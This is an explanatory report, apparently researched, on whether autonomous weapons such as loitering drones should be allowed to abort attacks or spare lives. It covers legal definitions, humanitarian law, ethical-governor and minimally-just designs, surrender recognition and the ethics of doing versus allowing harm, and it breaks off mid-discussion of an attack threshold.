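# Should an autonomous weapon be allowed to choose to preserve life, and what research would settle it?

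## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have used simple versions since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer ones search the ground for tanks. Most of the argument about these weapons concerns killing, particularly whether a machine should ever make that decision. This report covers the less familiar question of whether armed forces should ever let such a weapon decide to spare someone's life.

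A loitering drone is a flying munition that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator has sent one to destroy an enemy truck. The drone finds the truck and starts its dive, and a person steps out of the cab with raised hands. Jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody can call the drone back. If it carries on, it will probably kill someone who is trying to surrender. If it breaks off, the truck will survive because of how software classified a camera image.

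Letting the drone make that decision could mean two things. It could have only a power to hold fire, where a human orders the attack and the machine may stop or abort it but may never start one. Or it could have the full choice, where the machine decides both whether to attack and whether to spare. With the full choice, the software, not an operator, selects the truck as a target and decides to leave the person alive, and it will make both decisions again for whatever comes down the road next.

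An objection to one of these often doesn't apply to the other. Finding it monstrous for software to pick out a human being to kill is not in itself a reason to oppose an abort function, which can only reduce the killing that humans ordered. A commander who expects the enemy to fake surrenders has a good reason to dislike the abort function, even if humans choose every target.

Three disputes are also often confused. The first is whether it is acceptable for a machine to hold this authority at all. The second is about the evidence, including how often software would miss a surrender or mistake a man waving to his friends for one surrendering, and whether a tired soldier would do better. The third is about who should decide whether to allow it, such as a commander, a defense ministry, a parliament or a conference of states. Progress on one dispute need not bring progress on the others. A trial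 might show that the drone recognizes raised hands 99 times in 100, but someone who thinks machines should never make the decision could reasonably still object. Even a conclusive moral case for holding fire would not give a drone manufacturer the authority to install the feature on its own initiative.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Discussions usually start from the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on how the US military develops and fields these weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator can override it. It is semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model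 of tank does not.

So the category of the drone in the example depends on its order. It is semi-autonomous if sent against this truck at this crossroads, but autonomous if sent against any truck of that model along the road, even though the hardware, the software and the person with raised hands are the same. The power to hold fire makes sense in both cases, which is another reason to distinguish it from the full choice. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive, so the American wording may have changed since.

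The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate to uphold international humanitarian law, the law that governs how war is fought. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) uses a working definition close to the American one, in which an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. The ICRC accepts that this definition covers weapons already in service, including systems that defend ships and bases against missiles and rockets, and some loitering munitions.

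Some definitions are narrower. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow adds the condition that the weapon must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He wants to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships. The UK Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in 2011, according to Air University, describing autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". A government using that definition could support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it already has.

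These differences determine whether autonomous weapons already exist. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. His main example is the Phalanx gun. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator switches on the algorithm and the gun picks its own targets. Sparrow's definition excludes the Phalanx. The broad definition suits the question of sparing better, because simple weapons can also have the ability to hold fire.

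Autonomy also comes in degrees. The US Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) places weapons on a continuum according to how precisely humans specify the target in place, time and description, and how much freedom the machine has in carrying out the task. A landmine has almost no freedom of action. A robot ordered to hunt down one named man across a region has a precise target but a great deal of freedom, and it troubles people about as much as a robot soldier would. On this view, a weapon has a definite degree of autonomy only once someone has set it going with particular orders, which fits the truck example. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military system do not always transfer to another. They treat munitions that guide themselves only over the last stretch, weapons that are autonomous throughout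 an engagement, and swarms as separate cases.

### What "choose" can mean for a machine

The simplest way for a machine to choose is to follow a fixed rule. A landmine "decides" (the scare quotes are Sparrow's) to explode when its pressure sensor registers enough weight. A missile-defense system checks the speed and direction of an incoming object and fires if they fall within set limits. Rules of this kind can also spare people without anything we would call mercy. The Congressional Research Service imagines an air-to-air missile whose software evaluates the airliners in the area and rejects them as targets.

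A machine can also choose by classifying under uncertainty. Horowitz describes a loitering munition that flies to an area, turns on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier trained to recognize Russian tanks. It attacks if the classifier identifies a tank and otherwise moves on to the next image. The classifier produces a score rather than a certain answer, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be for the munition to attack.

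That threshold is where much of the moral weight sits, and a little arithmetic shows why. The system can make two kinds of error. A wrongful attack hits a protected person or object that the system took for a lawful target. Mistaken restraint leaves a lawful target alone because the system took it for something protected. Write *p* for the estimated probability that the thing in view is a lawful target, *c* for the cost of a wrongful attack and *m* for the cost of mistaken restraint. Attacking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pm*. Attacking is the cheaper option only when

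*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the drone should attack only when *p* is above 0.99. The software supplies *p*, and may supply it badly. The 99 comes from people, who build it into the design whether or not they notice doing so. (The formula is for cases of real doubt. It gives no license to kill someone whom the attacker knows to be surrendering because the truck is valuable enough.)

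The most demanding sense of "choose" is weighing reasons. A soldier who lowers her rifle when a man raises his hands understands that he is surrendering and that she therefore owes it to him not to shoot. She can weigh that obligation against her orders and later explain what she did. Sparrow argues that this kind of judgment requires a grasp of concepts such as intention, rights, legitimacy and justice, and he expected computers to remain incapable of it for the foreseeable future. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) states that weapons with anything like moral agency do not yet exist and that all current weapons are tools used by operators.

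Sparrow was writing before large language models, which can now produce a fluent discussion of the surrender case in seconds. Philosophers can argue about whether that amounts to weighing reasons, but the argument has little bearing so far on weapons in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports no public sign that the Pentagon is using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, and Horowitz thinks language models are not ready for that use. Today's weapons choose in the first two senses, by rule and by classification, so when one of them "chooses to preserve life", it means that a rule or a score has blocked an attack.

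### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law settles part of the truck case without any ethical argument. The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and customary law binds states that have not joined it to much the same core rules.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. Detecting a weapon is not enough to identify a lawful target. Sparrow points out that in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honor, and that children climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds.

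Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No fixed ratio determines what counts as excessive. According to Sparrow, the answer depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means are available, and whether the chance to attack will come again, so a machine that applied the rule would need to know a good deal about the wider battle.

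The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty to cancel or suspend is the closest the law comes to requiring what the drone does when it breaks off an attack.

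Nobody may attack a fighter who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A fighter qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded to fight back, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The person beside the truck is therefore protected, whether as a surrendering soldier or as a civilian. The truck remains a lawful target, but lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must count harm to surrendered fighters as incidental harm, since the treaty's proportionality rule refers to civilians. A drone with enough battery might avoid the problem by climbing and circling until the person walks clear.

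Raised hands are easy to recognize, but Sparrow describes harder cases. A gravely wounded soldier, alone and unable to signal, may look to a robot just like a soldier lying in ambush, and a warship with a hole below the waterline may have the same radar profile as a working one. He considers a convention that fighters carry a "surrender beacon", but notes that it wouldn't help people too badly hurt to use it.

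All these rules forbid or restrict attacks, and none requires anyone to attack. A lawful target is a person or object that a force *may* attack, and a soldier who lets an enemy go breaks no rule of humanitarian law, though he may well break an order. The law therefore requires sparing the person with raised hands but only permits sparing an enemy soldier asleep in the cab. A weapon with the full choice would face both cases.

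The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in matters that no treaty covers. The ICRC treats it as a safety net, and acknowledges a debate over whether it is a binding test for weapons or only an ethical guide.

### Where the human stands

A human can approve each target, can supervise the weapon with the power to stop it, or can just activate it and let it run. The human is then said to be in, on or out of "the loop", respectively. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these terms to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. *Warfare* draws the lines differently. It counts the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defense as out of the loop even though a human can intervene, because no human can monitor and react anywhere near as fast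 as the machine.

In the truck case, an operator who approved the target did so before anyone stepped out of the cab. A supervisor could intervene only over a working radio link, and Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones already carry on alone when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometer. In either role, the human may have no control over the weapon in the last few seconds.

For this reason, much of the diplomatic argument is about the quality of control. Meaningful human control is the standard that a human must have enough understanding of an attack, and enough time and power to control it, for it to count as that human's decision. The ICRC asks for a sufficiently direct and close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. In practice, that means a predictable weapon, a human who can intervene, and limits on the types of target,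 the area and how long the weapon runs.

Many states support "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what it means. The Cove, an Australian Army site, reports that 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and contentious to negotiate with, and that "mindful" would be better. The United States instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop. It can be enough that a person assesses the situation and decides to launch. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, several states pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but delegations remained sharply divided, according to the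 Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

American policy already gives autonomous weapons a limited power to hold fire. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The Department of Defense adds that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A commander sets limits of time and area in advance, and a machine can check them against a clock and a map, but it has to recognize a person with raised hands for itself.

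## How a weapon can be built to hold fire

There are two main designs for making a weapon hold fire. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a program for autonomous weapons that select their own targets, and it checks every attack the weapon proposes. Minimally-just autonomy, which Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed about a decade later, leaves targeting to people and lets the munition decide only whether to hold fire.

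### The ethical governor

In 2009, Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype "governor" with US Army funding. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its firing hardware, and it can block a lethal command. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. Dennis and Fisher (2018) survey programs of this kind in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* and report that the field generally credits Arkin's as the first.

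The check begins when the control software proposes an attack. The governor turns the available sensor and map data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification carries a certainty score, and the target counts as identified only if its score passes a threshold that people set before the mission. (This is the threshold on *p* from the truck example.)

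The governor then checks the attack against its prohibitions and stops it if it violates any of them. Some prohibitions encode the laws of war, which stay in place from mission to mission and can be changed only with two-key permission. Others encode the rules of engagement, the orders that set when force is allowed on a particular mission.

After passing that test, the weapon may still fire only if at least one rule requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If no rule does, the governor withholds fire, even if the law permits the attack, and the robot carries on with its mission.

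If a rule does require the attack, the governor looks for the least harmful way to carry it out. It takes the most effective weapon on board and tries the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any point that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. If that harm is too high for the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or its operator can make another plan.

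Arkin's group demonstrated all this only in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its kill zone, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that leaves both buildings standing but may kill whoever is in the taxi. The group invented the blast radii and the table of acceptable harm for the demonstration.

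The prototype also depended on accurate identification of targets, and Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios supplied the necessary information up front. The demonstration therefore shows that the rules give the intended answer once the program has been told, for example, that a site is a cemetery and the people there are soldiers. That result is useful, but identifying the site and the people is the harder problem. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback", and he could not say whether the Pentagon meant to use the design.

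### Minimally-just autonomy

Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, call the governor "maximally just" because it has to reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality. Their own design only has to recognize a few things that are off limits. Humans assign the target through the normal targeting process. As the weapon approaches, its software looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and basic signs of surrender. If it unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area, the weapon abandons the order and follows a preset failsafe.

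The word "unexpectedly" limits this to things the planners didn't already know about. If they know about a red cross on a roof and have concluded that it is fake, the weapon is not supposed to overrule them. This leaves the hard judgment to people, but it also means that planners who are wrong about the cross can remove the building's protection.

The two designs ask very different things of their sensors. The governor needs a confident identification of the target, the positions of nearby buildings and what they are used for, an estimate of how many bystanders each possible strike would hit, and some way to detect that a fighter has surrendered or been wounded. The minimal design needs a detector for a handful of markings, a list of coordinates and a detector for surrender. Engineers can test each of these separately, and nothing has to be weighed against anything else. (Scholz and Galliott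 add fighters who are out of the fight only as a possible item, and admit that the recognition tasks range from easy to difficult.)

The design avoids much of the recognition problem by leaving people and objects off its list, though. Scholz and Galliott write that their weapon "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm" protected people. That goes too far, because a farmer walking past the truck wears no emblem and has no reason to surrender, so nothing on the list protects him. One of their own examples of a preventable tragedy is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives. Passenger trains don't carry protective emblems either, so somebody would have to add them to the list, and presumably buses too. A list that covered civilians in general would bring back much of the recognition problem.

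The design exists only as a specification. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, a journal version of the argument, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose making the design a recommended standard in states' legal reviews of new weapons. They also want the code and training images to be open to everyone, so that poorer countries could use them and researchers could look for weaknesses. They report no trial of a weapon with the block installed.

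### The surrendering driver in both designs

In the truck example, a drone with the minimal design breaks off its attack if it recognizes the raised hands, regardless of the truck's value.

The governor's decision depends on how its programmers classified the person. If they wrote a prohibition against attacks that would hit someone who has surrendered, the governor blocks the dive. If they classified him only as a bystander, the governor includes him in its estimate of collateral damage. Arkin's demonstration table permits even high collateral damage when the target has the top importance rating, so if the truck had that rating, the governor could approve the attack with the man in full view. The programmers would have to choose a side in the legal dispute over how to count surrendered fighters.

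Both designs fail if the software misses the driver's gesture, which might be kneeling, waving a shirt or lying face down. The governor's certainty threshold might save him if he were the target, but the target is the truck, which the software has identified correctly.

The designs differ more when the sensors fail altogether. The governor holds fire unless it has evidence that an attack is allowed and required, so without sensors it should not shoot. The minimal design carries out its order unless it detects something on the list, so without sensors it attacks. Galliott and Scholz reply that an enemy who damages the seeker in self-defense is not behaving like a protected person, so there is no need to block the attack. That argument works for a lone enemy with a jammer, but not if there is a medic fifty meters away from him.

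A protected emblem can also be hidden on the far side of a vehicle or under snow, and a thermal camera may not detect paint at all. Stored coordinates help with hospitals, but ambulances move, and coordinates don't help if the attacker ignores or mishandles them. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a case where forces struck a marked facility even though its GPS position had been transmitted.

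The timing of the check also matters. A drone diving at 50 meters per second covers its last 100 meters in two seconds, and in that time it would have to detect the gesture, confirm it over several images and pull up. In Arkin's simulation, the governor is on the aircraft and checks the attack before release, so it cannot stop a bomb that is already falling. Scholz and Galliott put their block in the munition itself, where it can keep checking as long as the munition can steer. This is an advantage of their minimal design for bombs and missiles, but not for a drone that is its own warhead, since there the aircraft and the munition are the same thing.

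### Why surrender is harder to recognize than an emblem

The red cross is designed to stand out and looks much the same everywhere, so finding it is at least a well-defined task for software. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) illustrates this with a standard object detector that picked out the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. One illustration doesn't give an error rate for smoke, darkness or steep angles.

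*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) explains at length why surrender is hard for a machine to recognize. A robot has to identify what people are doing as well as what they are. Telling that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up is harder than finding him in an image. Sparrow thought that even reliable object recognition from a moving machine was beyond the best systems in 2015. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so that part of the argument is out of date.

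His other reason has held up better. The actions that signal surrender vary between countries and between types of military unit, and the two sides may follow different conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing several intentions. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so clear that failing to see it would be unreasonable. Humans evolved to be good at reading such intentions, an advantage machines lack.

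One can accept all this and still think a drone could do some good with a crude detector. A weapon that broke off its attack whenever it detected two raised hands would miss many surrenders and would hold fire for some people who didn't mean to surrender. But it would still protect the driver in the example, without having to infer his intentions. Sparrow's argument is strongest against using such a detector to justify an otherwise unacceptable weapon.

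How reliable the detector must be depends on what people owe to someone who surrenders. Sparrow sets out three possible standards without choosing between them: what soldiers achieve in the field, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. Someone who judges the rules of war by their results should accept the first, because any machine that exceeds it saves lives. Someone who thinks the surrendering person has a right to protection will want at least the second, and might say that human limits don't excuse a machine's mistakes.

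If raised hands reliably turn a drone away, soldiers will learn to fake surrender, raising their hands whenever they hear a drone and picking up their rifles after it leaves. This is perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection to gain a military advantage. A drone might record that a group surrendered and then opened fire, but the next time that group raised its hands, the drone would still have to judge whether the surrender was real.

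Sincere surrenders also pose a problem, because a drone can't take prisoners. Sparrow argues that if no troops are nearby to take them in, people who surrendered to a drone would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then come to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous.

Galliott and Scholz have a better answer for faked emblems than for faked gestures. A false red cross is visible from the air, so a military can check it against the Red Cross's own information, but no such record exists for raised hands. They also consider markings altered to fool software. In one experiment, small changes to stop signs led a classifier to label them all 45-mph speed limit signs. Other researchers ran a detector on the same signs, and it identified them all correctly. The classifier had received perfectly cropped pictures,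 whereas a detector has to find the sign in the scene first, as a weapon's seeker would. Galliott and Scholz found this reassuring in 2018 but called for more research.

An emblem could also be electronic. The ICRC's digital emblem project mainly aims to mark the computer systems of hospitals and relief organizations, so that hackers can tell these systems are protected. Hinck and colleagues, who work at German military institutions, apply a similar idea to weapons. In their proposal, a hospital transmits a radar signal. The approaching weapon locates the source, looks up its position in a database of protected sites, exchanges a second radio signal with a tag at the hospital and then turns away.

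A digital system could add authentication. A trusted body could sign each emblem cryptographically and, unlike with a painted cross, revoke it after misuse. Hinck and colleagues suggest the ICRC for this role. But a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a passive radio tag holds about one kilobyte, so the certificate may need compressing. Enemies could also jam the signal or copy the system's effect to shield ordinary military targets. Misuse would be harder to photograph, and a force that disliked the feature could disable it and blame a software fault.

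None of this helps the driver much, because surrendering soldiers don't carry radar transmitters. Hinck and colleagues suggest putting radio tags on every handheld weapon in the world, so that a drone could treat anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that every manufacturer would have to take part and every existing weapon would have to be retrofitted. The scheme would also protect any fighter who removed the tag from his weapon. They also suggest pose estimation, in which software infers a person's state from the position of the body. The software would still have to tell the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush. Hinck and colleagues propose building a training set from drone footage posted online, but they present no detection results.

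### Simulation, proof and learned risk

Some later designs compare several possible actions rather than only vetoing a proposed attack. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each available action. In the simplest version, a person who stays safe scores 0, a person in a collision scores 4, and a person who falls into a hole scores 10. If every action is equally safe for people, the robot pursues its normal goal. Otherwise, it picks the action with the lowest score for people, even if that means bumping into someone to keep them out of the hole.

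Winfield's group tested this with small wheeled robots, some of which played humans heading for a hole. When one "human" was in danger, the rescuing robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the truck case, a machine that compares actions could find that it can circle until the person walks clear. But it would need to predict how a frightened person will move, which is much harder than predicting a toy-sized robot with a known program.

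Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine in a form they could verify by model checking, which examines every possible run of a program instead of a sample. They had to shrink the world to a simulated five-by-five grid. They proved that whenever the robot believed the first human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell into the hole. They couldn't prove that nobody would fall, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person.

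That proof covers only what the program does given the robot's beliefs, so it would hold equally well if the robot's camera were wrong. A similar proof for a weapon could establish that it always breaks off an attack after registering a surrender, but not how often it registers one.

The newest designs combine learned estimates with explicit rules. None of the following is a weapon. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model to judge whether a written description of an action is acceptable, and used it to govern a simulated robot arm. The model gives a probability *p* that the action is unsafe, and the governor computes a risk score:

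*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U* is the model's uncertainty (one minus the probability of its preferred answer), and *V* is the variance of its two probabilities. If *R* reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position.

Becoming more cautious when unsure is a good idea, but this formula barely implements it. With only two possible answers, the variance is highest when the model is most confident, so the third term largely cancels the second. The classifier also isn't ready to guard anything dangerous. It was right about 73% of the time and labeled about a third of the unacceptable descriptions (419 of 1,285) as acceptable. It also reads text, so another system would first have to describe the scene to it.

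Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, handle doubt more cleanly. Their filter takes a proposed action *u*₀ and replaces it with the action *u* that minimizes

‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *η*Ψ(*u*),

where Ψ measures how badly an action breaks the rules and *η* sets how much that matters. A further penalty grows as the system becomes less sure whether an action is acceptable. In a simulation with four moving agents, the full version cut near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. This suits steering, where small corrections make sense. For a decision to kill it has a drawback, since a penalty can be outweighed and a prohibition cannot. A weapon built this way could still hit the man if avoiding him required a large enough change of course.

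Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, keep the rules explicit but let people revise them case by case. One module works out which types of action are morally permitted, a second chooses the most effective permitted action, and a guard blocks anything else. A human adviser can tell the system that an action was wrong, why it was wrong and what it should have done instead. Their worked example is an AI therapist, and they mention two proof-of-concept implementations. In a weapon, this could let people add surrender gestures that the designers hadn't thought of, although the system would learn each one only after somebody had noticed the mistake.

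### Whether some choices are beyond any program

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that even a machine with complete information can't always make the right moral choice. In their military example, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles to cause mass crashes. An army drone lands on a suspicious vehicle, reads its code, and must use deadly force against the convoy if and only if the code is malicious. Although there is a right answer and the drone has all the facts, no program can get every case of this kind right.

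The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker for this existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes any program's code and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. The contrary program then runs forever if that program stops, and stops if it doesn't. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so the perfect checker can't exist.

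To apply this to the convoy, suppose someone could write driving software for any program *B* that, given an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of *B*. The software crashes the vehicle if *B* has stopped by then and otherwise drives normally. Each run finishes quickly, but some input causes a crash if and only if *B* eventually stops. A drone that could always tell safe driving software from malicious software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

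The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the paper's call for a ban on autonomous weapons suggests. It rules out a program that is right in every case, and Englert and colleagues concede that the bad cases may be rare and artificial. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real vehicle's computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, though in practice there are far too many.

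The drone could not always prove that a convoy is harmless, but it doesn't need that proof to hold fire. It could try the suspicious software on one input after another and attack only after finding an input that causes a crash. It would never destroy a harmless convoy, and given unlimited time it would catch every malicious one. However, there is no upper limit on how long the search could take, and the convoy might crash in the meantime. The argument is therefore a problem for a weapon with the full choice, which must be right both when it attacks and when it spares, but it has little force against a block that may err toward restraint.

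It has even less to do with the man beside the truck, because seeing whether he has his hands up doesn't require predicting the behavior of an arbitrary program. Englert and colleagues also don't claim that a human would check the code better.

They do worry that governments will cite the theorem to excuse war crimes as provably unavoidable errors. One of their remedies is to require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns arbitrary programs and a manufacturer can write one simple enough to verify. The rule "if the detector reports a surrender, break off" would be easy to verify, but the detector would still need testing on images of people surrendering.

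## Whether choosing to spare differs from choosing to kill

In November 2017, Australian AI researchers wrote to their prime minister asking for a stand against autonomous weapons. They warned that without one, machines would "determine who lives and dies". Galliott and Scholz quote the letter as a sign that campaigners want AI out of weapons altogether, even where it could only save lives. But the slogan conflates deciding who lives with deciding who dies.

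The argument for treating the two differently has four steps:

1. What is objectionable about autonomous weapons is that a machine decides that someone dies.
2. A machine that can only stop attacks never decides that.
3. Such a machine prevents some wrongful attacks.
4. So the power to hold fire is permissible, and perhaps required, even if the full choice stays forbidden.

This is the asymmetry argument. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to think machines are good judges in order to accept it.

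Duncan MacIntosh, in *Fire and Forget* (2021), rejects the first step of the asymmetry argument. He thinks that if we had to choose between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only the deserving, we would pick the robot. He cares about "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. If he is right, the asymmetry argument is unnecessary, because letting a weapon choose whether to kill or spare is no worse in principle than letting it choose only to hold fire.

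Some critics of autonomous weapons refuse to compare humans with machines in this way. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that it is often unclear whether critics reject the comparison itself or just expect machines to do worse. Letting a machine hold fire largely avoids this dispute, because the relevant comparison is between a human's order alone and the same order with a machine able to stop it. Nobody has to decide whether the machine is a better judge than the human.

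### People who die because a weapon held fire

Suppose the drone has no power except to stop attacks, and the operator sends it against a crew about to fire rockets at a town. One of the crew lifts both arms to steady the launcher. The drone classifies this as a surrender and breaks off its attack, which allows the crew to fire the rockets and kill six people.

A defender of the block can answer that the rocket crew killed those people and the drone only failed to prevent it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's view that the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be saved, so overriding it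 requires weightier reasons. On his view, a force might have to accept some risk to the town to avoid killing a man who may have surrendered.

(None of this requires treating the drone as a moral agent. The people who do or allow the harm are the ones who install the block, knowing that it will sometimes misread a gesture.)

It isn't obvious that breaking off an attack counts as allowing harm, though, because help was already on its way. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes a similar puzzle. Your financial adviser wrongly believes you want to donate enough money to save a stranger's life, and you call to stop him while he is on his way to make the payment. The question is whether you have killed the stranger or let him die.

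The puzzle comes from Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), which proposes a test. Withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if the aid was still in progress and needed more from the person giving it. By this test, calling off the drone looks like letting die, since the drone hasn't protected anyone yet and still has to reach the launcher. Demolishing a finished flood wall would look more like killing.

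The test is less clear if someone other than the rescuer stops the rescue, for example if a manufacturer installs a block that the commander never wanted. In *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, Hanser (1999) argues that preventing a rescue belongs in a separate category because it is a way of doing harm but is morally on a par with letting die. So on either account, the six deaths are easier to justify than six killings would be.

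The deaths that restraint allows still count for a lot. If we must let two people die rather than kill one, then the way someone brings about an outcome must matter more than a whole human life, which McMahan finds hard to believe. Even on Quinn's view, letting someone die without justification could be as bad as killing someone without justification. And if the town is the commander's own, he probably has a special duty to protect it. The difference between doing and allowing makes mistaken restraint less bad than it would be if only the number of deaths mattered, but a designer still has to count it as a serious harm.

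### When a veto becomes a choice

A machine that can stop attacks can end up choosing targets. Suppose an operator orders the drone to destroy either of two launchers in a yard, each with a crew of three. The block detects a red cross beside the left-hand launcher and rules it out, so the drone dives on the right-hand one. A human approved both targets, but the block determined which three people died. If it rejected nine of ten approved targets, it would in effect have chosen the tenth.

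Designers can prevent this by making every abort end the attack, so that the drone leaves the yard and waits for a new order instead of moving on to the next candidate. A mistaken abort then has worse consequences, since one false alarm saves both launchers, but without this feature the machine sometimes decides who dies.

The failsafe needs similar care. A drone can climb away, but a bomb that has already left the aircraft will land somewhere. If it steers away from a hospital and into a field where people are working, blocking the hospital strike has killed them. So before launch, a human has to choose where a diverted weapon will come down and check that the area is empty.

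A different worry is that a rule for when a weapon aborts an attack also determines when it continues. Suppose the driver surrenders by waving a shirt, but the software doesn't recognize the gesture and the drone kills him. Because the software checked for surrender first, one could say that the drone chose not to spare him.

I'd be wrong to call this a second death sentence, a defender might say, because the driver would have died without the block too.

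 The order to attack is what killed him, and the block merely failed to undo it.

Philosophers also have trouble classifying the human's part in this. An operator who could recall the drone and doesn't is allowing a harm that he set in motion. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports Hanna's argument that attempts to distinguish such cases from merely allowing harm tend to make them equivalent to doing harm, and vice versa. Someone defending the block doesn't need to settle this, because the operator launched the drone and is responsible for the attack either way. But the defense works only if he would have ordered the same attack without the block. It fails if the software is deciding who dies because he sends drones at doubtful targets and relies on it to sort them out.

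### How sure a weapon should be

The threshold on *p* from the truck example now has to cover the people in the town as well. With *K* for the badness of a wrongful attack and *S* for the badness of mistaken restraint, including any deaths that the attack would have prevented, the weapon should attack only if

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *S*).

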